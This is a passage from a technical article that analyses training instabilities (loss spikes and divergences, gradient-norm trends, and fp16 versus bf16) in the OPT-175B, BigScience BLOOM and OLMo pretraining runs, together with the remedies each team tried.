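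It is unclear how well the rule predicted success. Zhang and colleagues don't count the restarts that met both conditions and still failed, or the promising checkpoints they rejected. They also lowered the learning rate when they restarted, so a restart could have succeeded because of the smaller updates rather than the choice of checkpoint. The rule is reasonable and fits what is known about fp16, but the OPT record contains no test of it.

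According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, which draw on the full logbook, the engineers spent large parts of the day watching curves in TensorBoard and used them to decide when to pause a run, go back to a checkpoint or reduce the learning rate. One logbook entry refers to "12.52a", which suggests that the team had divided run 12 into dozens of numbered segments by then. Many of those segments would have begun because a machine broke, not because of a problem with the loss.

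### The other changes Meta tried

The paper lists these changes during training:

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate and restart from an earlier checkpoint | Run recovered and continued |
| Gradient clipping limit lowered from 1.0 to 0.3, early in training | Better stability |
| Plain SGD in place of AdamW | Progress stalled quickly, so the team switched back |
| Loss scale reset | Some divergences ended, others did not |
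| Newer version of Megatron | Less pressure on activation norms, higher throughput |

Meta originally planned to raise the learning rate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps and then lower it gradually to a tenth of that over 300 billion tokens. The schedule it actually used included repeated cuts, and Zhang and colleagues report that these changes clearly affected validation loss.

The planned peak learning rate was high for the model's size. In the OPT family, the peak generally falls as models get bigger, from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the 66B model, but for the 175B model it goes back up to the same value as for the 6.7B model. An excessive learning rate that engineers corrected one crisis at a time probably doesn't explain the instability alone, because the 66B model, with a lower peak and the same batch size, also needed several restarts, and Teague's minutes describe it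 as even less stable. The minutes contain errors (they give 300 million training tokens where the paper has 300 billion), but the remark about stability is unlikely to be a typing error.

Tighter clipping limits how much one unusual batch can contribute. Suppose the gradient norm is normally 0.2 and one batch has a norm of 5. Under the old clipping limit of 1.0, this batch enters Adam's average of gradients at five times the usual size, and under the new limit of 0.3, at one and a half times. In the average of squared gradients, it counts 25 times as much as a normal batch under the old limit and 2.25 times as much under the new one. OPT used β₂ = 0.95, so this second average covers only about the last 20 steps, and a single outlier can dominate it for a while.

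If most gradients had norms above 0.3, the new limit would also have shrunk the ordinary ones, and Adam would have cancelled most of the effect. The paper doesn't report how often clipping occurred.

AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient. Plain SGD drops Adam's running averages and moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. This removes any instability those averages cause, but makes the updates tiny unless the learning rate is much higher. With a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and a gradient clipped to 0.3, one SGD step has a total length of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ across all 175 billion weights, whereas Adam can move each weight by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The plateau is weak evidence about SGD unless the team raised the rate to match, and the paper doesn't report the rate used. Teague's minutes describe the attempt as an approximation to SGD, which makes the result even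 harder to interpret.

Resetting the loss scale is the most informative of the failed fixes. It should help if a passing event had pushed the scale down and the run was losing small gradients as a result. It shouldn't help if activations were overflowing in the forward pass or gradients had really exploded, because the scale would drop again. The mixed result suggests that the run wasn't in the same state at every divergence. Zhang and colleagues don't offer this explanation, though, and a few recoveries could have been luck.

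The Megatron result is odd because two versions of Megatron, NVIDIA's library for splitting large models across GPUs, ought to calculate the same function. If a new version lowers the activation norms, the likely reasons are a difference in rounding, a corrected bug or a changed default setting. The team had already lost early experiments to a bug in its code for splitting layers across GPUs, so another software fault wouldn't be surprising. The paper doesn't identify the change responsible.

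Meta also acted on the gradient norm before the 175B run began. In experiments with a 1.3B model, some parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, tended to cause spikes in the norm. The team took this as a sign of instability and removed them. It kept eight parts, among them Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and USPTO (patent texts). We can't tell how many parts it dropped because of the spikes, since some were, according to the paper, "otherwise deemed unsuitable". The 175B model was trained without the removed text and still diverged repeatedly, so that text can't have been the only cause of instability, though removing it may have prevented worse problems.

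### A structural anomaly without a proved cause

The OPT divergences were almost certainly structural by the tests set out earlier. They came back after restarts, in two successive full-scale runs and through several changes of settings, including a switch of activation function from GeLU to ReLU in run 11. A similar 66B model had the same kind of trouble, so a cause specific to one set of weights or one broken machine is unlikely. The activation norms drifted upward before the failures, or at least alongside them. We don't know whether the loss would have recovered by itself, because the engineers intervened.

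The fourth test, removing a suspected cause, is inconclusive. The run recovered each time the team lowered the learning rate, but they had to lower it again later. Lowering it may have only reduced the symptoms. It is also possible that the highest stable learning rate fell during training, in which case the learning rate was part of the cause.

fp16 is the other obvious suspect. Both of the warning signs concern numbers that are getting too large for the format, and Teague's minutes record the failure to use bf16 as an oversight. But the collapsing scale is poor evidence against fp16. In an fp16 run, any sufficiently violent growth ends in overflow, whether it began with the data, the optimizer or a bug, so the scale would collapse in all of these cases.

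More specifically, fp16 could have done harm by rounding away small updates to the weights. Narang and colleagues recommend keeping an additional copy of the weights in fp32 to prevent this. When they updated 16-bit weights directly, their speech model lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues write that OPT-175B kept Adam's averages in fp32 and the weights in fp16, but they don't mention an fp32 copy of the weights. If there was none, some updates may have been lost. It is doubtful that this would cause sudden divergences rather than slow learning.

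Researchers at Meta later proposed a theory that places the cause in Adam itself, and it has more bearing on Marin's 32B run.

Better records of the internal statistics might have narrowed down the cause. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) compares small models that diverged because of either a raised learning rate or noise added to the data. The high-learning-rate runs diverged when one internal statistic reached around 4,000, and the noisy-data runs diverged when it reached around 1,800. These thresholds were similar across model sizes. Nobody knows whether they would hold at 175B, but the result is a reason to publish the values of internal statistics, and the OPT paper describes only their direction.

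Idle nodes cost $2,500 per hour, according to the logbook, so a day-long controlled comparison on the whole cluster during the run would have cost about $60,000 and delayed the model by a day. Teague says the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by debate.

This warning is mostly absent from later runs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* explains that bf16 needs no loss scaling because it covers almost the same range as fp32, which is one reason BLOOM used it. Its rounding is about eight times as coarse as fp16's. Activations can still grow in bf16, and they can grow much further than in fp16 before anything overflows. Since there is no loss scale to collapse, an operator who isn't plotting the activation norms may notice nothing until the loss is affected.

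## What the BigScience chronicles recorded, from 13B to BLOOM

BigScience ran into much the same trouble a few months before Meta did. The collaboration trained a 13B model in the summer of 2021, then spent months on a 104B model that never became reliably stable, and trained the 176B BLOOM from March to July 2022. The 13B and 104B models used fp16, and BLOOM used bf16. All three ran on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

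### The 13B run and its broken gradient norm

The 13B run wrote one log line every ten steps. These are the main fields around its largest spike:

| Step | Loss | Loss scale | Gradient norm | Skipped steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,030 | 2.77 | 32,768 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,040 | 2.77 | 65,536 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,050 | 7.34 | 8,192 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,060 | 8.72 | 4,096 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,070 | 7.65 | 4,096 | 0.000 | 0 |
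| 29,080 | 7.19 | 4,096 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 29,090 | 6.85 | 4,096 | 0.000 | 0 |

At the loss peak, the model's typical probability for the right token had fallen from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 6,100. The gradient norm would have been the obvious thing to check next, but the log's field for it was unusable. The logged count of zero skipped steps was probably wrong too, because the loss scale fell from 65,536 to 4,096, which takes four halvings, and each halving comes with a skipped update.

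That left the loss scale as the only evidence about the gradients. The program had just doubled it from 32,768 after a long series of steps without overflow, so no gradient in that series can have exceeded about 2 (the fp16 maximum of 65,504 divided by 32,768). Within 20 steps, a value overflowed at a scale of 8,192, which requires it to be above about 8. The largest gradient had therefore probably grown at least fourfold. Activations too large for fp16 could also have caused the overflows, but then the scale would most likely have kept falling. Instead, it settled at 4,096 while the loss started to come down. In the OPT-175B divergences, the scale crashed towards zero.

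The team let the run continue. The loss took about 500 steps to recover, or roughly three hours at 22 seconds per step. A second spike, half as large, came a bit later and passed quickly. The engineers discussed possible causes but found no definite answer. Both spikes were noise by the definitions used here, since the loss recovered without any change to the run.

The gradient-norm field began to show numbers later in the run, during which the team often updated its software. At step 43,680 the printed norm was 17,224.723, next to an unremarkable loss of 2.64 and a loss scale of 131,072. Dividing one by the other gives

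17,224.723 / 131,072 ≈ 0.13

which is an ordinary gradient norm. BLOOM's log has 0.132 at the end of its first pass through the data. The likely explanation is that the program printed the norm before dividing out the loss scale, but this is an inference from a single line. That line is also the last one before a faulty GPU stopped the job, so a corrupted number is conceivable, though a random error would hardly turn into such a normal value after division.

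If the inference is right, the repaired field was still nearly useless as an alarm, because it printed the product of the gradient norm and the loss scale. In a spike, the gradients grow and the loss scale shrinks, so the two changes can cancel out. If the true norm rose sixteenfold, from 0.13 to 2.08, while the scale fell from 65,536 to 4,096, the printed value would be about 8,500 both before and after. On a normal day, the curve would double every time the scale doubled, which would look alarming even though the gradients had not changed. A reader can correct for this using the raw log, which gives the printed norm and the scale on the same line, but not from the plotted norm alone.

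The code of DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that BigScience used to spread its models across GPUs, indirectly supports this. The change list of DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism* includes the items "Unscale grad norm" and "Fix grad norm scaling", but doesn't identify which runs were affected. Similar errors have appeared since. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* (2026) corrects the reverse mistake, in which the program divided gradients by 65,536 without first multiplying the loss. DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* concerns a norm that was wrong when several GPUs shared a layer. As that title suggests, a wrong norm can damage training, because gradient clipping uses it. The value printed during the 13B run doesn't show which version of the norm the clipping code used.

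The run's most serious problem didn't show up in any of these fields. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* that the finished 13B model averaged 47.09% on 27 benchmark tasks, while an OpenAI model about half its size scored 49.28%. They attribute the gap to the 13B model's training data, the English part of the OSCAR web text. Their 1.3B models support this. After 112 billion tokens, the one trained on OSCAR scored 41.72% and the one trained on the Pile scored 42.79%. A loss curve can't reveal this kind of weakness, because a model can get steadily better at predicting poor text.

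### The 104B experiments

BigScience built the 104B model partly to practise training an unstable model. BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* gives the purpose as learning "how to deal with training instabilities" and describes the model as an unmodified GPT-2 design with extra-wide layers. The run's specification, *tr8 104B wide*, lists a layer width of 16,384 values, which is 512 times the number of layers. The normal ratio is 150 to 200.

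Training was harder than planned, and the first attempts broke down within a few thousand steps. The team was uploading public log files by September 24, 2021, less than three weeks after the 13B run ended, and was on its eleventh experiment by October 18. Returning to an earlier checkpoint usually only postponed the failure. The problem was clearly structural, since it recurred after restarts and in many configurations.

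The change that first got the model past those early steps was to the starting weights. A program draws them at random with a certain spread (standard deviation) σ. Each output of a layer is a sum over h inputs, where h is the width, so if the inputs have a spread of 1, the outputs have a spread of about

σ · √h

The default in Megatron, NVIDIA's training library, was σ = 0.02. At a width of 1,600, that of the largest GPT-2, this gives 0.8, and signals shrink slightly. At 16,384 it gives 2.56, so every such multiplication more than doubles them. The team switched to a published rule,

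σ = √(2 / 5h)

which makes σ · √h equal to 0.63 at any width. For the later, narrower version of the model (h = 11,600), this came to 0.0059, and the engineers used 0.006. The code then divides σ by √(2 · number of layers) for the matrices that write each layer's result back into the running vector, so with 64 layers those began about eleven times smaller still.

The second helpful change was embedding norm, an extra layer normalisation right after the table that turns tokens into vectors. For a vector x whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation s, layer normalisation computes

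LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/s + δ

where γ and δ are learned. The idea came from trying out bitsandbytes, a library that includes an embedding layer of this type. The team found that embedding norm helped a lot with the spikes from which the model otherwise didn't recover. It has weights of its own, so a team has to include it from the first step and can't use it to rescue a run in progress.

A later theory, from *Spike No More*, suggests why the two changes work together. During backpropagation, a layer normalisation divides the gradient by roughly the spread of its input. If the token vectors start with a spread of 0.006, the gradient grows about 170-fold, and this amplification can compound over many layers. The paper argues that the popular practice of shrinking certain initial weights limits gradient growth along one path through the network but worsens it through the layer normalisations. Embedding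 norm starts the running vector at a spread of about 1, so the layer normalisations after it barely amplify the gradient. BigScience found the combination by trial and error two years before the paper, and nobody measured these gradients in the 104B model, so the theory is consistent with the outcome but has not been shown to explain it.

Two other measures helped less reliably. In experiment 11, the team halved the peak learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵. This worked until about step 11,500, when there was a huge spike that took about 2,000 steps to recover from. The team then put the experiment on hold. The latest public script goes back to the original rate, which BLOOM also used. The team also tried restarting from a checkpoint before the trouble and skipping the data from the affected steps, for example steps 8,401 to 8,800.

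A longer list of changes failed to stabilise the model:

- **A new random seed.** The trouble usually moved to another point in the run. Since the seed changes the order of the data, this is evidence against a few bad batches as the whole cause. It also makes the successes of data skipping look less like the removal of bad text and more like a lucky change of path.
- **A lower β₂ in Adam, 0.95 in place of 0.999.** The team kept it anyway because the model trained faster with it. A setting in a final script is therefore not proof that it helped with stability.
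- **Other shapes.** The latest script has 64 layers of width 11,600, which gives a normal ratio and almost the same number of weights.
- **A safer order of calculation in attention.** This version scaled the queries and keys down before multiplying them, which gives the same scores with less risk of overflow on the way. If overflow at that point had been the main problem, this should have solved it.
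- **A longer warm-up and curriculum learning**, which begins with easier or shorter text.

The engineers also varied weight decay and gradient clipping and found no benefit. Meta reported that tighter clipping improved stability, so the two records conflict on one of the easiest remedies to try.

BigScience logged every tenth step of its 13B run, but the launch script for the 104B model, *tr8-104B.slurm*, logs every step. The purpose, as *tr8 104B wide* explains, was to find the text behind a glitch in the loss. Because the order of the data is fixed, a step number is enough to look up the exact sequences. At the full batch size of 2,048 sequences, logging every step narrows the search from 42 million tokens to 4.2 million.

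Logging the loss at every step also helps distinguish a batch of strange text from one that causes a harmful update, a difference that a ten-step average hides. The program calculates the loss on each batch before the model learns from it. If the text is merely strange, the loss is high on that step and normal on the next. If the batch causes a harmful update, its own loss may look normal, and the loss jumps one step later and stays high. Anyone who then searches only the high-loss batch will miss the text that caused the jump.

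The same script saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, compared with every 1,500 for the 13B model, so that a rollback would lose less training progress. Its loss scale started at 4,096 and could not go below 1, a value Meta also later used as the lower limit for a healthy checkpoint.

### What changed for BLOOM

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the 104B model "a complete failure" after several months of work, and attributes this mostly to fp16. It illustrates the format's narrow range by saying that 255 × 255 overflows, but 65,025 just fits, and 256 × 256 is the first square that doesn't. The Megatron and DeepSpeed teams, which had trained a 530B model, also advised BigScience against fp16. The V100 GPUs used for the 104B model did not support bf16, but the A100s that became available for BLOOM did.

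bf16 requires care of its own because it is so coarse. Neighbouring bf16 numbers differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their value. In BLOOM, each of eight copies of the model processed 256 sequences per step, two at a time, and added up the 128 resulting gradients. By the end of such a sum, each new gradient is only about 1/128 of the total, the size of one or two rounding steps, so adding in bf16 would distort it badly. DeepSpeed's developers wrote an optimizer for BLOOM that added the gradients up in fp32. This took another four bytes of memory per weight.

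BLOOM's single loss spike lasted about 200 steps, compared with about 500 for the large spike in the 13B run. But BLOOM's steps were much slower, and at the full batch size, 200 of them took nearly six hours.

Besides bf16, cleaner data, embedding norm and smaller starting weights, several other settings differed from the first 104B attempts, and some of the changes predated BLOOM:

| Setting | First 104B attempts | Latest 104B script | BLOOM |
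|---|---|---|---|
| Width × layers | 16,384 × 32 | 11,600 × 64 | 14,336 × 70 |
| Number format | fp16 | fp16 | bf16 |
| Spread of starting weights | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.0048 |
| Embedding norm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position encoding | Learned | Learned | ALiBi |
| β₂ | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Data | English OSCAR | English OSCAR | 46 languages and code, cleaned |
| GPUs | V100 | V100 | A100 |

The 104B script already included embedding norm and small starting weights. If that setup also failed, the two measures weren't enough in fp16 on OSCAR text. But the setup may have done better than "failure" implies. A folder in BigScience's *tr8b-104B-debug2* is named "emb-norm-14.6k", which suggests that an attempt with embedding norm reached 14,600 steps, though it's not known whether it could have finished.

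The main remaining explanations are the number format, the data and ALiBi, which encodes position by lowering attention scores with distance. The team found that ALiBi made training smoother. None of the three can be a complete explanation. The 13B model finished in fp16 on OSCAR, and BigScience trained the smaller versions of BLOOM, up to 7.1B, in fp16 on the new data. Meta also completed OPT-175B in fp16, though with great difficulty. Training in fp16 can therefore succeed, but it plausibly leaves very large models much less margin, and advice from other teams supports this view. The deciding test would have been to train the 104B model in bf16 on the old data, but the V100s did not support bf16.

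According to BigScience, one of the new data's three sources was still OSCAR, in a newer release that the team filtered heavily.

Le Scao and colleagues found that embedding norm lowered benchmark scores. They trained two 1.3B models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, and the one with embedding norm averaged 42.24%, compared with 43.46% for the one without. Random guessing scores 33.3%, so the model with embedding norm gained about 12% less over chance. The model without it had already scored 42.79% after 112 billion tokens, so the model with embedding norm was still behind after nearly three times as much training. Each model was trained only once, so part of the gap could be luck.

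BigScience still included embedding norm in BLOOM. This was a reasonable precaution, since a 1.2-point loss is minor compared with a failed run on a one-off grant of computing time. The team later acknowledged that bf16 might have made embedding norm unnecessary. All the experiments in which it helped used fp16, and the loss was measured on a model too small to need it.

### What BLOOM's operators attended to

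The written routine for BLOOM dealt mainly with jobs and storage rather than the loss. The person on call had to restart the job if the hourly pulse script found it neither running nor queued. A separate script watched the file system. Every day or two, someone had to copy each 1,000th-step checkpoint to long-term storage, delete most of the others, and check that at least two more jobs were waiting. The engineers surely looked at the curves too, but the instructions set no limit for the loss or the gradient norm.

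The team planned for rollbacks by keeping the last 15 to 20 intermediate checkpoints in case a problem came to light late. At the initial setting of one checkpoint every 250 steps, these covered about five or six days. The team ran benchmarks much less often, testing 29 tasks every 10,000 steps, or about every twelve days. One evaluation took around 20 hours on a single GPU. If only benchmarks could reveal a fault, all the intermediate checkpoints might already have contained it by the time it was found, and the team would have had to return to a checkpoint from long-term storage.

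The gradient-norm field in BLOOM's log seems sound, but its values are hard to compare across batch sizes. The norm was 0.765 at step 3,707 of an early test, with a batch of 16 sequences, and 0.132 at step 85,376, with a batch of 2,048. Averaging over 128 times as much text reduces the random part of a gradient about elevenfold, so the larger batch alone could account for the whole decline. The lower norm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training had become more stable.

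None of the logged fields could show whether copies of the same weights had stopped matching. BLOOM's training setup split each large weight matrix across four GPUs, but each GPU held its own copy of small sets of weights, such as those of the layer normalisations, and the four copies should always have been identical. In July 2022 the team moved the run from 48 machines to 24, which required converting the checkpoint, and the conversion averaged some of these copies. BigScience warned in its instructions that the loss would differ very slightly afterwards because of the averaging. Averaging identical copies changes nothing, so the warning implies that the copies were no longer identical.

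A likely cause is an error in gradient clipping. The DeepSpeed change list for bf16 also includes "Also clip all tp rank parameters", where "tp rank" means one of the GPUs that share a layer. If the program had clipped the gradient for one copy but not the others, the copies would have received different updates. BLOOM ran on a development branch of this code, but the list doesn't mention BLOOM, so the connection is a guess. Subtracting one copy from another would have exposed any drift immediately and with very little computation, because each layer normalisation in BLOOM has only 28,672 weights.

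## Gradient norms in the OLMo and GLM-130B runs

Teams can track the gradient norm in every number format, unlike the loss scale, and most plot it next to the loss. AI2's OLMo records are especially useful for judging which problems it can help predict, because they cover a run that spiked but finished, a larger run that failed, and AI2's experiments to find out why.

### Fast spikes that operators let pass

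AI2 trained its first 7B model twice. On the dashboard page *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, the operators note that this run, unlike the other, had a series of "fast spikes". They kept it going because it always recovered quickly. They later believed that a bad random initialisation of the weights had caused the spikes.

Each of these spikes was noise by the definitions used here, but the series as a whole was structural if the operators are right about the cause. Their explanation is hard to check. Chance is very unlikely to have made the initial weights too large or too small overall, because in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical size for a 7B model, the spread of the 16.8 million random entries differs from the intended value by only about 0.02%. A wrong setting or a flawed method is more plausible, but the operators don't specify either in their note, and they mention no rerun with fresh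 weights.

The team decided to continue because the loss had recovered after each spike. That was reasonable given what they knew, but past recoveries are weak evidence of whether the next spike will be worse.

### The slow rise and the failed 70B run

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two worrying trends in the gradient norm of a later model, OLMo-0424. The norm spiked more often than the loss did, and its larger spikes often preceded spikes in the loss. The norm also grew slowly over the whole run, and the spikes became more frequent as it grew.

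The fact that spikes in the gradient norm often preceded spikes in the loss is weaker evidence of a warning than it seems, because when both are common in the same period, one will often follow the other by chance. In *K2-V2*, both kinds of spike clustered in the first half of training. The analysis in *K2-Horizon* allowed for this by controlling for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last one, and it found a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike.

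AI2 also tried to train a 70B model in early 2024 and failed. Dirk Groeneveld, who leads OLMo's pretraining, described the failure in a podcast interview for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter. The model stalled after about 1.3 or 1.4 trillion tokens. Fast spikes became more frequent as it trained, and it blew up whenever the gradient norm reached 0.4. The team lowered the learning rate, increased the batch size and changed other settings. Each change let the run go a little further before the norm returned to 0.4 and the model blew up again.

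By the tests set out earlier, this was clearly a structural anomaly. The figure of 0.4 is less useful than it looks, though. It is well below the common clipping limit of 1.0, so clipping at that limit would not have affected most steps. Its meaning also changed when the team raised the batch size. Random differences between sequences average out better in a larger batch, so a norm of 0.4 then implied larger underlying gradients than before. Groeneveld gave the number from memory, after the release of OLMo 2.

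A slow rise in gradient norm doesn't always lead to failure. In the run for K2-V2, a 70B model, the gradient norm drifted upward until halfway through training, then fell, and the run finished. An operator watching the first half could not have distinguished that rise from the start of a failure.

Experiments at 70B were too expensive, so AI2 looked for the same symptoms in its 7B model, which had both the spikes and the slow growth even though it had trained to the end without failing. The team could tell from a test run of about 12 hours whether a change had improved the numbers. They compared the 7B model with Amber, an open model from the LLM360 project that had neither symptom, and changed one or two things at a time until the curves were smooth.

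Few public records include a healthy model as a control. Here, the control gave the team a known good setup to work towards. The method's weakness is that the team was treating symptoms in a model that could keep training despite them. The largest OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models have 32 billion weights, so the fixes haven't been tested at the size where training failed.

### How many alarms a healthy run sets off

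AI2 compared the OLMo 2 test runs by the spike score of their gradient norms. The spike score is the percentage of values in a series that lie at least seven standard deviations from the rolling average of the last 1,000 values.

Seven standard deviations may seem extreme, but a run has so many steps that a lower limit would go off constantly. If the gradient norm of a healthy run followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), a run of 80,000 steps would produce this many false alarms:

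| Standard deviations above the average | Chance at each step | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1,820 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 108 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00008 |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.0000001 |

The two-deviation rule taught in statistics courses would flag one in 44 healthy steps, while the seven-deviation rule would flag almost none. The spike score also counts unusually low values, which doubles the expected number of false alarms, but that number is still negligible.

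Real gradient norms have much heavier tails than a normal distribution. A norm can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its distribution is skewed to the right. Most batches are ordinary mixtures of text, but a few contain something odd, such as a long table of numbers, that produces a far larger gradient. One harmful update can also leave the weights in a state where the next several gradients are large.

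Suppose the logarithm of the gradient norm is normally distributed and about two thirds of the norms lie within a factor of 1.35 of the typical value. The seven-standard-deviation rule then flags about 3 steps in 80,000. If the factor is 1.65 instead, it flags about 31. Both runs are healthy, so all of these flags are false alarms. Because the false-alarm rate depends on how much the norm normally varies, spike scores are most useful for comparing runs with the same data and batch size.

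*OPEN-1B* (2026) reports on a small model trained in the open. The model's gradient norm exceeded the clipping limit of 1.0 on 0.16% of steps after warm-up, or about 130 of the run's 81,000 steps. These steps were isolated and the run recovered from each at once, which fits batches of unusual text, such as text that repeats a few tokens. An alert set at 1.0 would have raised about 130 false alarms. The run also skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5, which happened on only two batches, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88.

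The spike score also misses slow growth. It compares each value with the average of the last 1,000, and that average follows any slow trend. If the norm doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 over 300,000 steps, it rises by less than 0.001 within the window, so the score doesn't register the growth. To see a rise like the one in the 70B run, an operator has to look at a plot of the whole run.

### Repeated text and the spikes it triggered

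The OLMo team inspected the batches where spikes occurred and found many long sequences in which the same n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) was repeated. AI2 removed every document in which an n-gram of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more. As a safeguard, the training program also checked for such sequences while loading the data and masked them so they didn't count towards the loss.

Walsh and colleagues compared a run with masking to one without it. Masking removed many of the spikes in the gradient norm, but not all, and did not affect the norm's slow growth. Repeated text therefore triggered many of the spikes, but something else was making the gradients larger over time. A team that tracked only the number of spikes would have thought the problem mostly solved.

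It is surprising that one bad sequence can affect the norm of a whole batch. OLMo 2 7B averaged its gradient over 1,024 sequences per step. For one of them to add 1.0 to the norm by itself, its own gradient would have to be about 1,024 long. If the usual norm is 0.2 and comes entirely from random differences between sequences, an ordinary sequence has a gradient about

0.2 × √1,024 = 6.4

long. The bad sequence would therefore need a gradient about 160 times the normal length.

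Repetition could produce that. In ordinary text, the gradients from different positions point in different directions and partly cancel. In a repeated passage, the positions are nearly identical, so their gradients point the same way and add up. If the gradients at all 4,096 positions pointed the same way, their sum would be 64 times longer than if their directions were random (4,096 instead of √4,096). Larger errors at each position could account for the rest. AI2 doesn't give a mechanism, so this is only a possible explanation.

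The link between repeated text and spikes is also not deterministic. AI2 found that

- the same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data,
- it could cause a spike with one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle, and
- sequences associated with a spike also appeared in other batches that didn't spike.

A gradient depends on the weights as well as the text. Once a model has learned to continue a repetition, it makes almost no error on it, so the gradient is close to zero however long the passage is. A few thousand steps earlier, or in a model of another size, the same passage can produce a large gradient because the model predicts it badly. Adam's running averages also differ from step to step, so the same gradient can lead to a harmless update at one point and a damaging one at another.

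Repeated text is thus better described as a trigger than a cause. In the small-model experiments of *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, masking 0.2% of tokens, chosen for their high loss, removed the visible spikes but also made the models learn less well. Masking repeated n-grams should harm learning less, since a model has little to learn from seeing the same few tokens repeatedly.

### Changes to the model and the optimizer

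Groeneveld calls the initialisation the biggest difference between OLMo 1 and OLMo 2. OLMo-0424 drew its starting weights with a spread that depended on the layer. The matrices that write each layer's result back into the running vector had a spread of

σ = 1/√(2 · d · l)

where d is the model's width and l the number of the layer. At a width of 4,096, this is 0.011 in the first layer and 0.002 in the 32nd. OLMo 2 uses 0.02 everywhere.

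To compare initialisations before training, AI2 used a measure called the growth exponent. The team passed 50 random documents through a freshly initialised model and recorded the activations in the first and last layers. It averaged them over all documents and positions to get one vector for each of the two layers, v and v′, and calculated

λ = (1/number of layers) · ln(‖v′‖/‖v‖)

The team did the same for the gradients with respect to the activations. A value of zero means that signals keep their size as they pass through the network. Small departures from zero compound with depth. At λ = 0.05, signals grow fivefold over 32 layers and 55-fold over 80, so a flaw that is tolerable in a 7B model can be much more serious in a deeper one. The new initialisation preserved the size of activations and gradients better than the old one. The measure averages the vectors first, so it can miss growth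 in the parts that differ from token to token and cancel out in the average.

Short comparisons favoured the wrong initialisation scheme. According to Groeneveld, AI2 had chosen the old one because it was "absolutely better for a long time" in tests of 100 or 200 billion tokens. The trouble appeared only after a 7B model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

BigScience had to abandon the same standard deviation of 0.02 for the initial weights of its 104B model, but that model was originally four times as wide. At a width of 4,096, each multiplication by a weight matrix enlarges a signal by only 28%. OLMo 2 also normalises what each layer adds, which limits the damage if the weights are too large.

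That normalisation was another of the changes. OLMo-0424 rescaled the input of each attention and feed-forward block, the two parts of a layer, but put no limit on the output. OLMo 2 instead rescales the output before adding it to the running vector:

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Neither reordering the normalization nor adding QK-norm gave good results alone. Together they lowered the spike score from 0.108 to 0.069 and reduced the slow growth in gradient norm.

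Since the scores are percentages, they would correspond to 54 and 35 flagged steps in a test of 50,000 steps. If spikes were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and clustering makes such a chance gap more likely. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The evidence on the switch to RMSNorm itself conflicts. OLMo-0424 used a layer normalisation without learned factors. AI2 compared the two types and found no difference, but the paired runs in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* showed a large one. Those runs used small models at deliberately high learning rates, so the learned factors may matter only when training is already close to unstable.

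### AdamW's epsilon and the shrinking embeddings

AI2 also lowered ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The gradient norm then settled much sooner and stayed lower. Walsh and colleagues explain that a smaller ε allows larger updates early in training, which helps the model learn faster during a period that is often unstable.

The old value was far from negligible. If a 7B model has a gradient norm of 0.4, the typical gradient of a single weight is

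0.4/√(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶

which is less than half of 10⁻⁵. With the old setting, a typical weight therefore moved only about a third as far as it would have with a negligible ε, and the size of the gradients affected the steps, which Adam normally prevents. If the norm rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the typical step became nearly 70% larger, as if someone had raised the learning rate. A slow rise in the norm may therefore have made the updates larger and the run less stable, which could have raised the norm further. AI2 doesn't report this feedback, and the estimate treats all weights alike, but it suggests how a harmless-looking constant could matter late in a run as well as early.

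The clearest explanation of the slow growth involves the input embeddings. Weight decay multiplied every weight by

1 − 0.1 · learning rate

at each step. At OLMo 2 7B's peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, this halves a weight every 23,000 steps, or about 97 billion tokens, unless gradients push it back up. The embeddings of rare tokens seldom get such a push.

*Spike No More* explains that small embeddings lead to large gradients because the input to the first layer normalisations is little more than the embedding. In AI2's comparison, weight decay gradually shrank the embeddings, and the gradient norm rose as they shrank. Without weight decay, the embeddings settled at a healthy size, and the spike score was 0.092 instead of 0.16.

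This is stronger evidence than a fix that rescues a live run, because the team measured the suspected cause, removed it in a controlled comparison, and saw the drift change along with the number of spikes. The team had also tried all the remedies from *Spike No More*, but they affected how fast the model learned, so it exempted the embeddings from weight decay instead.

AI2 adopted all these changes together, along with z-loss, so it isn't clear that shrinking embeddings caused the 70B model to fail. Groeneveld said he wanted to undo a few of the changes later to find out which were necessary. With the combined recipe, a 7B model trained normally at four times the usual peak learning rate. At ten times, it had several loss spikes during the warm-up and didn't fully recover, and the team soon abandoned the run.

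### What happened in later OLMo models

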